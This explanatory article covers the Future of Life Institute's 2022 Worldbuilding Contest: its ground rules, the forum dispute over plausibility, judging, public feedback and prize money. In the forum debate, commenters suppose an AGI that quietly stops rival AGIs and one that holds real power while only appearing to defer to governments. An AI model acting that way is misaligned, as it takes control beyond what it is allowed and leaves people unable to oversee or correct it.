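# The Future of Life Institute Worldbuilding Contest: Judges, Judging Process and Prize Money

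## What entrants had to submit and the standards they were judged by

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) Worldbuilding Contest was a 2022 competition for detailed, hopeful and believable pictures of a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2045. FLI, which organised the contest, is a US-based nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from transformative technologies and developed the Asilomar AI governance principles. Individuals and teams from anywhere in the world could enter, and FLI advertised about $100,000 in prizes.

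Worldbuilding means inventing a fictitious world in enough detail that stories can take place in it. Novelists do it informally, and Hollywood employs people to do it professionally. In the Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), a February podcast interview, Aguirre gave the example of Star Wars, where faster-than-light travel is easy and AI has stalled at human-level robots. He said a viewer who knows these rules would be surprised to see something from Star Trek. FLI wanted people to apply the same craft to the real world's future. It hoped for entries from well outside its usual circle, and in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2022 Newsletter* (2022) it invited economists, filmmakers, students and science fiction fans as well as AI researchers.

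The Future of Life Institute (FLI) set out four goals when it announced the contest on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. It wanted to get people thinking more positively about the future, find ideas for its own policy work and projects, meet new collaborators, and improve how it talks to the public about risk. FLI had already held a worldbuilding meeting with similar rules, the 2019 Augmented Intelligence Summit, which brought together 40 or 50 people. Aguirre recalled that the meeting produced the idea of AI assistants with a duty to act in their user's interest, as a doctor or lawyer must, and that this idea led to two published papers. FLI therefore had reason to think that an invented world could contribute to real policy. Its critics later based their best argument on this ambition.

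The contest opened on 1 January 2022 and closed on 15 April. FLI planned to name the finalists on 15 May, take comments from the public for a month, and announce the winners on 15 June.

### The ground rules and the four parts of an entry

Every worldbuild, as FLI called an entry, had to accept seven ground rules about 2045:

- The year is 2045.
- AGI is at least five years old.
- Technology is moving fast, and AI is transforming the world "sector by sector".
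- The US, the EU and China keep up a steady but uneasy balance of power.
- India, Africa and South America are rising quickly.
- Challenges remain, but there has been no major war or other global catastrophe.
- The world is not a dystopia, and its prospects look good.

Yelizarova explained on the podcast that FLI used "AGI" to mean AI at least as good as a human at every task. Aguirre described the other rules as deliberately conservative. AI was to be the one great change, and the rest of the world was to stay fairly recognisable so that entrants would concentrate on AI. Aguirre also admitted that there was "a little bit of tension" between such a powerful technology and such a familiar world, and left entrants to resolve it.

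The first part of an entry was a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one data point for each year, or 48 events and 24 data points in all. An event might be the founding of an institution or the signing of a treaty. A data point was a number, such as a rise in GDP. Judges would mark down an entry that covered fewer than 23 of the 24 years, though FLI did not say by how much, and an entry that covered fewer than ten faced disqualification.

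For the second part, entrants wrote two short stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each following one person through a day in 2045. For the third, they answered 14 questions, most with a limit of 250 words per answer. Several questions were about the hard parts of the ground rules: how the world had kept AGI safe and under control "at least so far", how it had avoided arms races, and who held decision-making power in the US, the EU and China. Others were about inequality, life expectancy among the richest 1% and the poorest 20%, and how people found fulfilment.

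The last part was an original piece of art, video, music or other non-text media made after the contest opened. Videos and music could be no more than five minutes long. This requirement annoyed some of the forum's readers. One was a confident writer but had no visual talent, and another planned to feed prompts to an online image generator until it produced something decent. Defenders replied that written fiction alone doesn't draw most people in, and that FLI was encouraging people to enter as teams anyway.

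FLI also required the four parts to fit together. For example, the stories were to mention or explain some of the institutions and technologies introduced in the entrant's answers. Judges could check this without taking a view about the future. If an answer described a new international body that kept AGI under control, the timeline should include its founding date, and a character in one of the stories might well encounter it.

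### What FLI meant by plausible and aspirational

A worldbuild had to follow the ground rules and be plausible and aspirational. FLI referred entrants to "Your Mission" on the contest's website, worldbuild.ai, for definitions of both words. *Worldbuilding competition*, a page on FLI's main site, explains that "plausible" meant believable and internally consistent, but that the worlds were speculative and contestants "were not limited to the most probable scenarios".

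To meet the plausibility standard, an entrant had to persuade a reader that a world could come about and that its pieces fitted together, but did not have to show that it was likelier than the alternatives. FLI said this latitude let entrants be as hopeful as possible, which would help FLI learn what sorts of world people find desirable and how one might get there.

On the podcast, Aguirre added that the world should make sense, be consistent with itself, obey the laws of physics and contain technology that could plausibly exist by 2045. The last two requirements exclude worlds like that of Star Wars, which could pass a test of internal consistency alone. A few weeks before the deadline, Jones (2022) wrote in *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* that a major part of the challenge was to envision a "scientifically and geopolitically realistic world" that humanity could actually reach in the next 20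 years. This standard is stricter because a world can be believable in a story without being reachable from the present. Entrants who had read only the launch post might not have known that it applied.

FLI described the other standard more loosely. Aguirre described an aspirational world as one "that we would like to inhabit", good "unironically and unapologetically". Yelizarova set a lower bar in *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022), a news article published in May after FLI had chosen the finalists. "We're not trying to push utopia," Yelizarova said, explaining that the point was to show futures that are not dystopian, so that people have something to work toward. The two descriptions are compatible, but a judge who applied Aguirre's would reject some entries that met Yelizarova's.

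Neither of them required perfection, and an entrant who described a world without losers would have struggled with two of the 14 questions on the entry form. These asked which human rights people respected less in 2045 than in 2022, first in the US and then in a country of the entrant's choice. The ground rules also included ongoing challenges and an uneasy balance of power. FLI did not say whose hopes counted. Yelizarova expected no consensus on what a good future is and said that FLI was not pushing any particular one. That left the question to the judges and to anyone who commented during a month of public feedback.

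FLI's launch post, podcast and main contest page include no scoring sheet and no weights for plausibility, aspiration or the four parts of an entry. Entrants could not tell from them whether an excellent film would make up for weak answers, or whether a daring but less plausible world would beat a more cautious one. Judges could also award extra prizes at their discretion. Aguirre said a judge who loved a film might reward it even if the rest of the worldbuild was not a winner, which suggests that the main prizes depended on the whole entry.

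A similar challenge in 2026 had more explicit criteria. Entrants first had to take a free course from Existential Hope, a Foresight Institute programme, which was introduced in *Worldbuilding hopeful AI futures*. Existential Hope's *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course* lists four things the organisers looked for, with a question or two to explain each: imagination (does the world show something new?), ambition grounded in reality (could one trace a path to it from today?), coherence, and hopefulness, described as "Not perfect, but meaningfully good without feeling naive". The last three closely match FLI's standards, but FLI had no counterpart to imagination. Like FLI, Existential Hope published no weights for its criteria.

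### The dispute over whether the standards fit together

FLI's launch post drew 55 comments on the forum. Many were friendly, but the longest exchanges were about whether an entry could satisfy the ground rules and still be plausible.

The first commenter expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, and with it a technological singularity, a burst of change so fast that the world afterwards is unrecognisable. On that view, AGI could not have existed for five years while AI was still spreading through the economy one sector at a time, so any story that kept to the rules would be implausible and would leave its readers with wrong assumptions.

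Czynski, the harshest critic in the thread, argued that the rules failed even if progress was slower. If AI systems could improve themselves at all, Czynski said, there would be upheaval in geopolitics and in nearly every industry at once, so the rules described "no takeoff at all" (takeoff is the climb from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it). Czynski also cited "Eutopia is Scary", an essay in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a truly good future would frighten people today, much as the present would amaze and disgust Benjamin Franklin. Czynski concluded that a future both pleasant and familiar was false and that using it in public messaging was lying, and urged entrants to flout the rules.

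A commenter who claimed part of the responsibility for the two disputed rules replied that FLI had wanted a scenario that was "interesting (AGI) but not too interesting". FLI had kept the rest of the world much as it was, in the spirit of varying one thing at a time, and was not claiming that such a world was the most likely. The commenter added that the pooled forecast on Metaculus was then roughly a 20% chance of a takeoff lasting more than 60 months. This is a fair answer to the charge that the timing was impossible, since a one-in-five chance is plausible in the ordinary sense of the word. But the chance that all seven rules hold together must be lower, and FLI never said how improbable a world could be and still count as plausible. Another participant did mention a figure, disputing that a world without power upsets was implausible "if by implausible you mean < 5%".

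In a second reply on timing, a commenter who was apparently the person others in the thread called Rohin suggested that, because "AGI" is a vague term, an entrant could apply it to the AI of about seven years before the singularity, and so write about a society with two years still to go. When Czynski objected that even a slow takeoff would be too fast, Rohin responded with a calculation based on one influential definition of slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles once over eight years before it first doubles in two. Doubling in eight years means growth of about 9% a year. If growth reaches that rate halfway through the eight years, and the AI of that moment is called AGI, four years of the slow doubling remain, followed by the two-year doubling and, later still, the singularity. The singularity would then come more than six years after AGI, which is longer than the five years the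 ground rule required.

The arithmetic works, but only with a modest definition of AGI. On the podcast the following month, Yelizarova defined AGI as at least human level at every task, which leaves less room for a modest reading. Czynski objected for a different reason, that the disruption would be massive even on Rohin's schedule. The arithmetic doesn't resolve this objection, because it shows only that the years can fit, not that the US, the EU and China would still be in balance at the end of them.

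Jackson Wagner addressed the geopolitical question. Wagner had no connection with FLI, as Wagner noted in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, and had not yet entered the contest. Wagner argued that the contest was about 2045, not some final state of civilisation, so the essay on frightening utopias had limited relevance. Wagner also argued that people who had solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, might well ask their AGI to go slowly. They could request 15% economic growth for 30 years and no big wars. Czynski replied that a second or third developer would soon build an AGI with no such restraint. Another commenter thought a true AGI could quietly stop its rivals, and the disagreement remained unresolved.

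A commenter with the username kokotajlod offered an ingenious reading of the rules. The AGI already has mature technology but releases it gradually because people have asked it to spare them the shock. It also holds the real power, but people still want their old institutions to matter, so it delegates decisions to Washington, Brussels and Beijing, and increasingly to governments in Africa and South America. This world meets each ground rule on its face. Wagner could not speak for FLI but thought this was exactly the work the contest called for, and a commenter who did speak for FLI, "at least somewhat", agreed with most of what Wagner had written. That was not a ruling, but it suggested that entrants had wide latitude in how they met the rules. Kokotajlod's reading also partly supports Czynski, since the world stays familiar only because a superhuman system keeps it that way.

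On 21 January, FLI added a note to its post explaining that the ground rules were assumptions meant to turn entrants' attention to how the world might avoid power upsets, wars and catastrophes as AGI arrives. This settles part of the dispute over the rules. If they are the terms of an exercise, entrants do not have to defend them as a forecast, and judges assess how good a route each entrant found to avoiding those outcomes. The note does not address the objection that no such route exists.

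kokotajlod's other objection went deeper, because it applied even if the rules were perfectly achievable. Whether AGI turns out well depends partly on things nobody can choose, such as how fast takeoff is and how hard alignment proves to be. Entrants who must produce a good ending will be tempted to set all of these to their most convenient values. kokotajlod compared it to asking people in January 2020 for optimistic stories about COVID. The writers would make the virus less infectious and less deadly than it was, the masks and vaccines better, the public more obedient. A government that planned from those stories might impose lockdowns harsh enough to do economic and psychological damage and too mild to control the virus.

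As a remedy, kokotajlod proposed that entrants start from a realistic world and then show the actions that steer it somewhere good. The actions could be extremely hard to pull off, since a hard goal is still something to aim for, but kokotajlod considered it cheating to reach the good ending by assuming favourable facts. kokotajlod said FLI should announce that realism about the unchangeable background was an important criterion and that judges would grade harshly any entry that seemed to be "playing on easy mode". kokotajlod thought it was even more important to warn whoever later drew lessons from the entries, including FLI's own policy staff.

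FLI's commenter accepted the principle, replying that the interesting part was how things might turn out well "due to agency rather than luck" and that FLI would consider adjusting the rules to emphasise this. The ground rules and entry requirements that FLI kept on its main site after the contest include no such adjustment. The closest is the line about realism in the March newsletter, but that line does not distinguish what people can change from what they cannot.

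The proposal would have been awkward to apply. To mark an entry down for assuming that alignment is easy, a judge needs a view of how hard alignment is, and informed people on the forum had just disagreed widely about such questions. In the COVID case, the facts about the virus soon became known, but nobody in 2022 could check how fast takeoff would be. FLI had also set several of the favourable assumptions itself, by ruling out major wars and giving every world five years of AGI without disaster, and judges could hardly penalise entrants for accepting them. FLI could have adopted a milder version by asking entrants to name the favourable assumptions their worlds depended on, but this wasn't among the 14 questions.

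Wagner had called the objection fair but not devastating, and had predicted that entrants would dismiss alignment as surprisingly easy. Wagner then entered the contest, became a finalist, and reported back in the thread. The entry described a world in which better institutions, including prediction markets, put humanity in a position to manage AGI wisely. Wagner admitted that the story made the spread of those institutions look effortless, when in reality it would be a long shot. Wagner was surprised that many of the other entries were so gloomy, full of megacorporations and climate crisis. They were seldom gloomy about alignment, and many contestants did not seem to realise that it was difficult.

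## How 144 entries became 20 finalists and a final ranking

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) counts 144 teams on its main contest page, made up of 352 people from 44 countries, an average of between two and three people per team. Twenty teams, or about one in seven, reached the final. FLI evidently counted people who worked alone as teams, because *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* also gives 144 as the number of entries, and one of the finalists in that article, Rebecca Rapple of Portland, Oregon, entered alone.

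Other counts are looser. Wagner wrote of about 150 submissions. Jones (2022), in *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*, wrote of "hundreds of applications", which is harder to square with 144. Jones may have been exaggerating a little or thinking of the 352 people, or more people may have begun an application than finished one. Each finalist's world had a number, and Wagner recommended World-429, so the numbering ran well past 144. Still, 144 is the better figure. It also appears in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Former Hackworth Fellow Envisions the Future of AI*, a Santa Clara University article about a finalist, Julian Dreiman.

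### The first review

In the Future of Life Institute's February podcast, Yelizarova said that the judges would take a month to pick the 20 finalists, which suggested that they would read every entry. But once the entries were in, Jones (2022) wrote in *FLI April 2022 Newsletter* that a review of all the applications had begun, and that the best would then go to "our panel of judges, who will decide the winners".

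FLI might have wanted that step because of the amount of reading. Each entry could include up to 5,750 words of stories and answers (two stories of 1,000 words, 13 answers of 250 and one of 500), as well as the timeline. At that length, 144 entries come to about 830,000 words, not counting the timelines. The media pieces could have added another 12 hours. The 20 finalists wrote at most 115,000 words of stories and answers, about as much as a long novel, which a panel of people with other jobs could read with some care.

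Jones did not say who did the first review. The FLI team, "led by project coordinator Anna Yelizarova", was delighted with the number and range of responses, which suggests that its members had at least looked through them by the start of May. FLI's own staff are therefore the obvious candidates, but FLI could equally have used volunteers or paid readers. Jones also did not explain how many people read each entry, what they had to look for, or how many entries they sent on. Some of the work, such as counting the years in a timeline, would have been mechanical. But deciding which worlds were among "the best" takes judgement, and a reviewer who found a daring world implausible could have eliminated it before a judge saw it.

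It is also not quite certain who chose the 20 finalists. The reviewers might have cut the field to 20 and left the judges only the ranking, or they might have passed on a longer list. The longer list is more likely, because the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports the development of ambitious technologies, wrote in the last week of May that the judges had selected the finalists. Its president was one of the judges, so it was in a position to know. How much the judges decided would then depend on the length of the list. They would have done most of the selecting if the reviewers sent them 70 entries, but not if the reviewers sent them 30.

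For most entrants, the choice of finalists mattered more than the final ranking. FLI had planned 18 ranked prizes, nearly enough for all 20 finalists, so the ranking would mainly determine how much each finalist won.

FLI announced the finalists on 15 May, as planned, or a few days later. Jones (2022) reported in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* that FLI had also named five honourable mentions. The overall winner was to come from the 20 finalists. Jones did not give reasons for the choices or say what separated an honourable mention from a finalist.

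The finalists were a varied group. Rapple imagined an AGI with a direct connection to nearly every human brain, which issues a currency that people earn through good deeds and that loses value if they hoard it. A trio from Nairobi described more than 1,000 "digital humans", raised much as children are, and online nations that people could join from anywhere. Dreiman's world had three AGI systems: a Chinese one based on state planning, a European one built around the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and an American one from a private company seeking profit. Dreiman reasoned that nobody else would have the computing power, money and government support to make one. This world fits the ground rule about an uneasy balance between three powers much more closely than Rapple's appears to, but both became finalists, so the selectors do not seem to have been looking for one kind of future.

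### The judges

Allison Duettmann, president of the Foresight Institute, is the only judge named in the sources. According to the notes to the institute's *Existential Hope Podcast*, she directs its programmes on molecular machines, neurotechnology, space, health extension and what it calls intelligent cooperation. She also co-edited *Superintelligence: Coordination & Strategy*, co-wrote *Gaming the Future*, and founded Existentialhope.com, a website that collects positive scenarios for the future. She has a master's degree in philosophy and public policy from the London School of Economics, according to SynBioBeta's *Allison Duettmann*, her speaker profile for a 2025 biotechnology conference.

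This is a natural background for judging hopeful futures and answers about arms races and institutions. Neither biography mentions experience of judging short stories, music or film, which made up a good part of each entry, though other members of the panel may have had it. FLI referred to "the judges" from its January newsletter onwards, but it did not name any of them or say how many there were in that newsletter, in those for April, May and June, in its launch post, on its podcast or on its main contest page.

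Aguirre and Yelizarova ran the contest and explained it in public, but none of these sources lists either of them as a judge. Jones listed the FLI team and the judges separately when explaining who would see the public's comments. This suggests that they were two different groups, although someone could have belonged to both.

Duettmann came from outside FLI, but her institute had interviewed the organisers Aguirre and Yelizarova about the contest on its podcast in April, the month entries closed. That was not improper, since neither guest was a contestant. It does show how small the community is, and several finalists belonged to it. One team of seven came from CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and CFI, a neighbouring centre that studies the future of intelligence. A judge who worked on the same problems could easily have known some of them.

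Contests often deal with this by removing names from entries or having judges step aside when they know an entrant. FLI's newsletters mention neither practice. The finalists' names were probably not secret by the final ranking anyway, because their worlds had been online for weeks and Wagner could describe a rival team's professional backgrounds. Only one judge has been identified, so outsiders can't check for connections between the panel and the finalists, though this isn't evidence of favouritism.

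### The public feedback period

Each finalist's world had its own page with a feedback form. Jones wrote that FLI wanted to know which worlds readers found plausible and which they found aspirational, the two standards entrants had worked to. FLI would share the answers with its own team, the judges and the worlds' creators. Jones added that readers' insights "could even contribute to future FLI work".

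Yelizarova made the strongest promise about how much the answers would count, on the podcast in February. She said members of the public would be able to vote, comment and say which futures they liked, and the judges would "use that to rank the finalists". She mentioned voting in the middle of a sentence she had just restarted, so it may not have been a settled plan. In its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, the Future of Life Institute had said only that it would invite the public to give feedback.

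By May the promise was closer to that modest version. Jones told readers that the judges would receive their views, but not that the judges would have to use them. CSER, announcing its team's place in the final, wrote that the winners would follow "feedback from the public", without saying how that feedback would affect the choice. When the results came out, Jones credited them to an "extensive screening, reviewing and judging process" and did not mention the public's part.

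The comments were most likely advisory. Yelizarova's description could still be accurate, since a judge who changed a ranking after reading the comments would have used them. But outsiders can't check this, because neither the June newsletter nor the main contest page gives a tally of votes, a count of forms received or a score for any world. FLI published four statistics, which cover teams, countries, individuals and finalists, and did not identify any world that moved up or down because of readers' comments.

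There were good reasons not to let the forms decide. Few people were going to read all 20 worlds, so a straight count would have rewarded whichever attracted the most visitors. A finalist backed by a large institution or popular blog would have had an advantage over someone working alone. Readers also came mostly through FLI's newsletter, Foresight's newsletter and the Effective Altruism Forum, whose audiences already cared about the subject. FLI would have learned little from their preferences about what most people want from the future, which was one of the things it hoped to learn.

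In a forum post in June, Wagner announced the finalists, told readers that FLI would love their feedback, and recommended some entries. Wagner was open about being a contestant and claimed to be "free to play favorites". The first entry recommended was a rival, World-313, by seven people with backgrounds in AI governance and existential risk. Wagner compared it to a UN report or a Kim Stanley Robinson novel. World-281 came next, for anyone who would rather read about hive minds orbiting the sun. Wagner listed their own entry, World-88, third, cheerfully remarked that it was of course the best and most deserving of attention, and gave it a much longer summary than any of the others.

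The fourth pick, World-429, was gloomier. In it, AGI hardly touches daily life while narrower AI remakes everything, and most people neither know nor care about the difference. Wagner also praised its short story and music. He briefly mentioned two more finalists, one for its four-page comic about a utopia whose government is chosen by lot, and the other from the Nairobi team. He did not single out the remaining 14.

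This was generous campaigning, since a contestant who only wanted votes would not have opened with two competitors. But readers who followed Wagner's links would have gone first to four of the 20 worlds, including Wagner's own, with a description already in mind. The descriptions also weren't always reliable. The creator of World-281 explained in the comments that Brightmoss, an organism in the story, did not really come from a flesh-eating fungus, although some characters believed a rumour that it did. The creator also directed readers to an appendix that examined the entry's proposals more critically.

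This helped anyone who wanted to understand the world properly, and it also meant that some readers were judging more than the entry itself. It is not known whether any judge read the appendix. Another commenter later congratulated someone in the thread, apparently Wagner, on a prize and on having "impressively well called" the outcome. Wagner's taste may have matched the panel's, but that doesn't show that the post influenced any of the judges.

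FLI asked the public about both standards, but the answers must have been more useful for judging whether a world was appealing than whether it was plausible. Readers know best whether they would like to live in a given world, so if hundreds of them had been chilled by a world the judges found delightful, the judges would have had good reason to reconsider. Readers can also notice when a story contradicts its timeline, but most lack the knowledge to judge whether three rival powers could share control of AGI.

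### A result two weeks late

FLI had planned to announce the winners on 15 June. *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI*, which was online by 25 May, and CSER's notice about its team still gave that date. But in the same week, the Foresight Institute told its readers to expect the winners in late June. FLI seems to have changed the date soon after naming the finalists, several weeks before the original date. Wagner had also heard "late June", and on 22 June the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics gave the exact day, 30 June.

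CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), dated 30 June, reports that the Cambridge team had won a second prize. FLI's newsletter listing the winners is dated 1 July, and in it Jones wrote that FLI was announcing them "today". Perhaps FLI posted the ranking on the contest's site on 30 June, as the Markkula Center had expected, and sent the newsletter a day later. Either way, the announcement came about two weeks later than originally planned.

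Jones did not explain the delay. The newsletter said that choosing an overall winner had been "no mean feat", but the date had moved before the judges could have got far with the ranking. The delay gave the public about six weeks with the finalists before the announcement, instead of the planned month. FLI's newsletters gave no cut-off date for feedback, so it is unclear whether the judges considered comments from the extra two weeks.

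The forms stayed open after the ranking was final. In the newsletter that named the winners, Jones reminded readers that they could still comment on all 20 worlds and said there were good ideas throughout the shortlist. These later comments could not affect the prizes, but FLI could still use them in its policy work.

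## How the prize money was divided

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) set the prizes when it opened the contest in January 2022. Its launch post listed four ranks of prize, plus extra prizes that judges could give at their discretion. FLI paid teams more than individuals and doubled the prize for a team of five, so the last column of this table shows what the prizes would have cost if every winner had been a team of that size.

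| Prize | Number | Amount each | Total | Total if all winners are teams of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Second | 2 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Third | 5 | $2,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Fourth | 10 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| All ranked prizes | 18 | | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Discretionary | Up to 5 | Up to $2,000 | Up to $10,000 | Up to $20,000 |
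| All prizes | Up to 23 | | Up to $70,000 | Up to $140,000 |

The top three prizes made up two-thirds of the ranked total, and the other 15 came to $20,000. The steepest drop was from second place to third, where the prize fell from $10,000 to $2,000. A judge's choice between second and third place therefore affected much more money than a choice between third and fourth.

### The bonus for teams

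The launch post did not mention the bonus for larger teams. Aguirre explained in the Future of Life Institute's February podcast interview that FLI wanted to encourage teams because working together would be more fun and more productive. A fixed prize discourages teamwork because each new member shrinks everyone else's share, so FLI offered "a bigger prize, if you enter in a bigger team".

A team of five that came first would win $40,000, or $8,000 each, while someone who came first alone would win $20,000. If the team's prize were also $20,000, each member would get only $4,000.

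The bonus reduced the cost of teaming up but did not remove it. Someone who thought only about money would join a team of five if it made them at least two and a half times as likely to win a given prize. With a fixed prize, it would have to make them five times as likely. Prizes rose so steeply with rank that joining a team could also pay off by moving an entry up one place. A person who came third alone would win $2,000, while each member of a second-placed team of five would get $4,000.

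Aguirre gave no formula, only the example of a team of five. The simplest rule that fits adds a quarter of the listed prize for each extra member, so a pair would get 1.25 times the listed amount and a trio 1.5 times, but FLI could equally have raised the prize in a few fixed steps. Aguirre also did not say whether the bonus stopped growing at five people, or how FLI would stop people from adding a friend's name to an entry to increase the prize.

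### Why the purse had several sizes

FLI advertised the prize total inconsistently. In its launch post, the total was $100,000 in the headline and "$100,000+" in the first sentence, and in its January newsletter it was "$100,000 plus". By February the podcast's host was describing it as "up to $100,000", which is still the wording on FLI's main contest page. In May, *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* gave the figure as "up to $140,000".

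None of these figures matches the listed prizes, which add up to $70,000 at most. The bonus for teams probably accounts for the difference. FLI did not publish its calculation, but awarding every prize in full to teams of five would have doubled the total from $70,000 to exactly $140,000.

If that is where the figure came from, the missing formula must have capped the bonus at double, because otherwise a large enough team could have pushed the total past $140,000. The formula must also have covered the discretionary prizes, since doubling only the ranked prizes gives $130,000. This is a lot to infer from one number in a news article, but no other simple reading of the schedule produces it.

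The $100,000 figure looks like a rounded guess at the likely cost. FLI could not know in January how big the teams would be, and it would have owed up to $70,000 if every winner had worked alone or up to $140,000 if they had all been in teams of five. The midpoint is $105,000. Teams ended up averaging 2.4 people, and if the winning teams had been that size, the 25% bonus per extra member would have brought the full schedule to about $95,000.

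$100,000 was therefore a good guess at the total. By this calculation, though, the total could have been well below $100,000 if lone entrants had done well, or well above it if large teams had, so it was wrong to describe the prize money as either "$100,000+" or "up to $100,000".

### Who won

Jones congratulated "Mako and all the FLI Worldbuilding Contest Winners" in the Jones newsletter of 1 July. The fullest account of the other winners is the Future of Life Institute's podcast series *Imagine A World* (2023), which has an episode on each of "the eight winning entries". These are almost certainly the worlds that came first, second and third, because there was one first prize, two second prizes and five third prizes.

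FLI's written notes to the series don't quite match this. They list three worlds in second place ("Peace Through Prophecy", "Core Central" and "Crossing Points"), although there were only two second prizes. They list three others in third place and give no place for "Digital Nations", the entry from Nairobi.

The host, Guillaume Riesen, resolves most of the difficulty in the recordings. In the Future of Life Institute (FLI) episode *What if we designed and built AI in an inclusive way?*, he introduces "Crossing Points" as a third-place winner, which contradicts the episode's own notes. In *What if we had digital nations untethered to geography?*, he calls "Digital Nations" a third-place winner too. With both in third place, the numbers match the schedule. A mistake in the notes is more likely than an additional second prize, which would mean that Riesen was wrong about "Crossing Points" and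 that FLI gave only four third prizes.

The error matters because "Crossing Points" had five creators. With its prize doubled, the team would have won $4,000 for third place or $20,000 for second.

The next table follows Riesen's version. The estimated prizes assume that each extra team member adds a quarter of the listed prize, up to double the listed prize. FLI has not confirmed these amounts.

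| Place | World | Creators | Main idea | Estimated prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | To Light | Mako Yass | Drones hand out a free pill that ends most diseases | $20,000 |
| Second | Peace Through Prophecy | Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich, Holly Oatley | New forms of government, aided by AI, strengthen communities | $15,000 |
| Second | Core Central | Seven researchers from Cambridge | A central AGI in Antarctica helps to run the world | $20,000 |
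| Third | Crossing Points | Elaine Czech, Vanessa Hanschke, Tashi Namgyal, Susan Lechelt, Nicol Ogston | AGI is rare and costly, and human nature has barely changed | $4,000 |
| Third | Digital Nations | Conrad Whitaker, Tracey Kamande, Dexter Findley | People belong to nations that have no territory | $3,000 |
| Third | AI for the People | Chi Rainer Bornfree, Micah White, J.R. Harris | Randomly chosen citizens make laws, and people can talk to animals | $3,000 |
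| Third | Hall of Mirrors | Michael Vassar, Matija Franklin, Bryce Hidysmith | AI splits society into groups that cannot agree on what is real | $3,000 |
| Third | Computing Counsel | Mark L, Patrick B, Natalia C | AI advisers improve lives after a war over advertising | $3,000 |

The Cambridge entry has two names. In its notice of the prize, CSER called the world "Meraki" and used "Core Central" for the supercomputer-based AI that oversees it. The Future of Life Institute's *What if global challenges led to more centralization?* lists the same seven people as the team behind "Core Central", so both names refer to one entry, which won one second prize.

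The results also explain why a forum commenter congratulated Wagner on predicting the outcome so well. Judging by their descriptions, all six finalists Wagner discussed in June finished in the top eight. The first three recommendations, including Wagner's own entry, took the first prize and both second prizes. Six finalists picked at random from the 20 would all finish in the top eight less than once in a thousand tries.

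Seven of the eight winning worlds came from teams. The eight had 28 creators in all, an average of 3.5 per world compared with 2.4 across the whole contest. FLI would have hoped for this result if teams do better work, but eight entries are too few to show that they do. The biggest prize also went to Yass, who appears to have worked alone, since FLI names teammates only for the other seven winners.

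Fourth place is harder to reconstruct. The Millennium Project (2022), a nonprofit that studies the future, announced on 30 June that its team was in the fourth-place group. It wrote that FLI had named the winners that day, so the ranking does seem to have come out a day before the newsletter. It also reported that about 500 groups or individuals had registered and 144 had finished their entries. The number of registrations would explain why its entry was number 468, and perhaps why Jones wrote of "hundreds of applications".

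Eleven other finalists placed outside the top eight. If FLI gave all ten fourth prizes to finalists, nine of these 11 also won one, and two won no ranked prize. The 11 include Julian Dreiman and Rebecca Rapple, who each entered alone and would each have received $1,000 for a fourth prize.

### What FLI probably paid

The estimates in the table add up to $71,000 for the top eight, compared with $50,000 before the bonus. Ten fourth prizes would have cost another $10,000 if all the winners were individuals and $20,000 if they were all teams of five or more, bringing the total for ranked prizes to between $81,000 and $91,000. If the bonus could more than double a prize, the Cambridge team of seven alone would have received another $5,000.

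The discretionary prizes are the largest unknown. None appear in FLI's notes to the podcast series or in the announcements from CSER and the Millennium Project. An entry that missed the final could perhaps have won one, since judges could reward a single part of a worldbuild. FLI had planned up to five of these prizes and named five honourable mentions in May. The honourable mentions may have been the discretionary prize winners, but the only evidence for this is that the numbers match. Five full discretionary prizes would have added between $10,000 and $20,000, bringing the total to between $91,000 and $111,000.

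This range comes from the schedule, not from payment records. FLI's main contest page does not give the amount actually paid. FLI is a US nonprofit, so its tax returns are public. The 2022 return is the obvious place to look for the figure, although it does not have to list one contest's prizes separately.

Individual shares varied more than the list of places suggests. Yass would have kept the whole $20,000. Two teams shared second place, but each of the three people behind "Peace Through Prophecy" would have received $5,000, and each of the seven members of the Cambridge team about $2,900. Each member of the third-place "Crossing Points" team would have received $800, less than the $1,000 due to a solo entrant in fourth place.

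### The 2024 contest

FLI organised its later contest, *Superintelligence Imagined*, more simply. It ran from 31 May to 31 August 2024 and invited creative work that would teach the public about superintelligence and its risks, whereas the 2022 contest had focused on hopeful futures. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), nine judges chose from more than 180 submissions. They gave one grand prize of $20,000, five prizes of $10,000, and seven honourable mentions.

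The top prize was the same in 2024 as in 2022. The total was also the same, at $70,000, counting every discretionary prize but not the bonus for teams. FLI divided the money among six winners in 2024, compared with as many as 23 in 2022. About one entrant in 30 won money in 2024, down from at least one in eight in 2022 if FLI gave all 18 ranked prizes that year. The smallest prize in 2024 was ten times the smallest ranked prize in 2022.

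The six prizes add up to the $70,000 that FLI announced, with nothing left over for a team bonus. Readers could therefore check the advertised total against the list of prizes, which they could not do in 2022. FLI may have added the grand prize after the launch, because the art publication FAD Magazine mentioned only five $10,000 prizes when it reported the launch. The magazine also named Aguirre, one of the 2022 organisers, as a judge.
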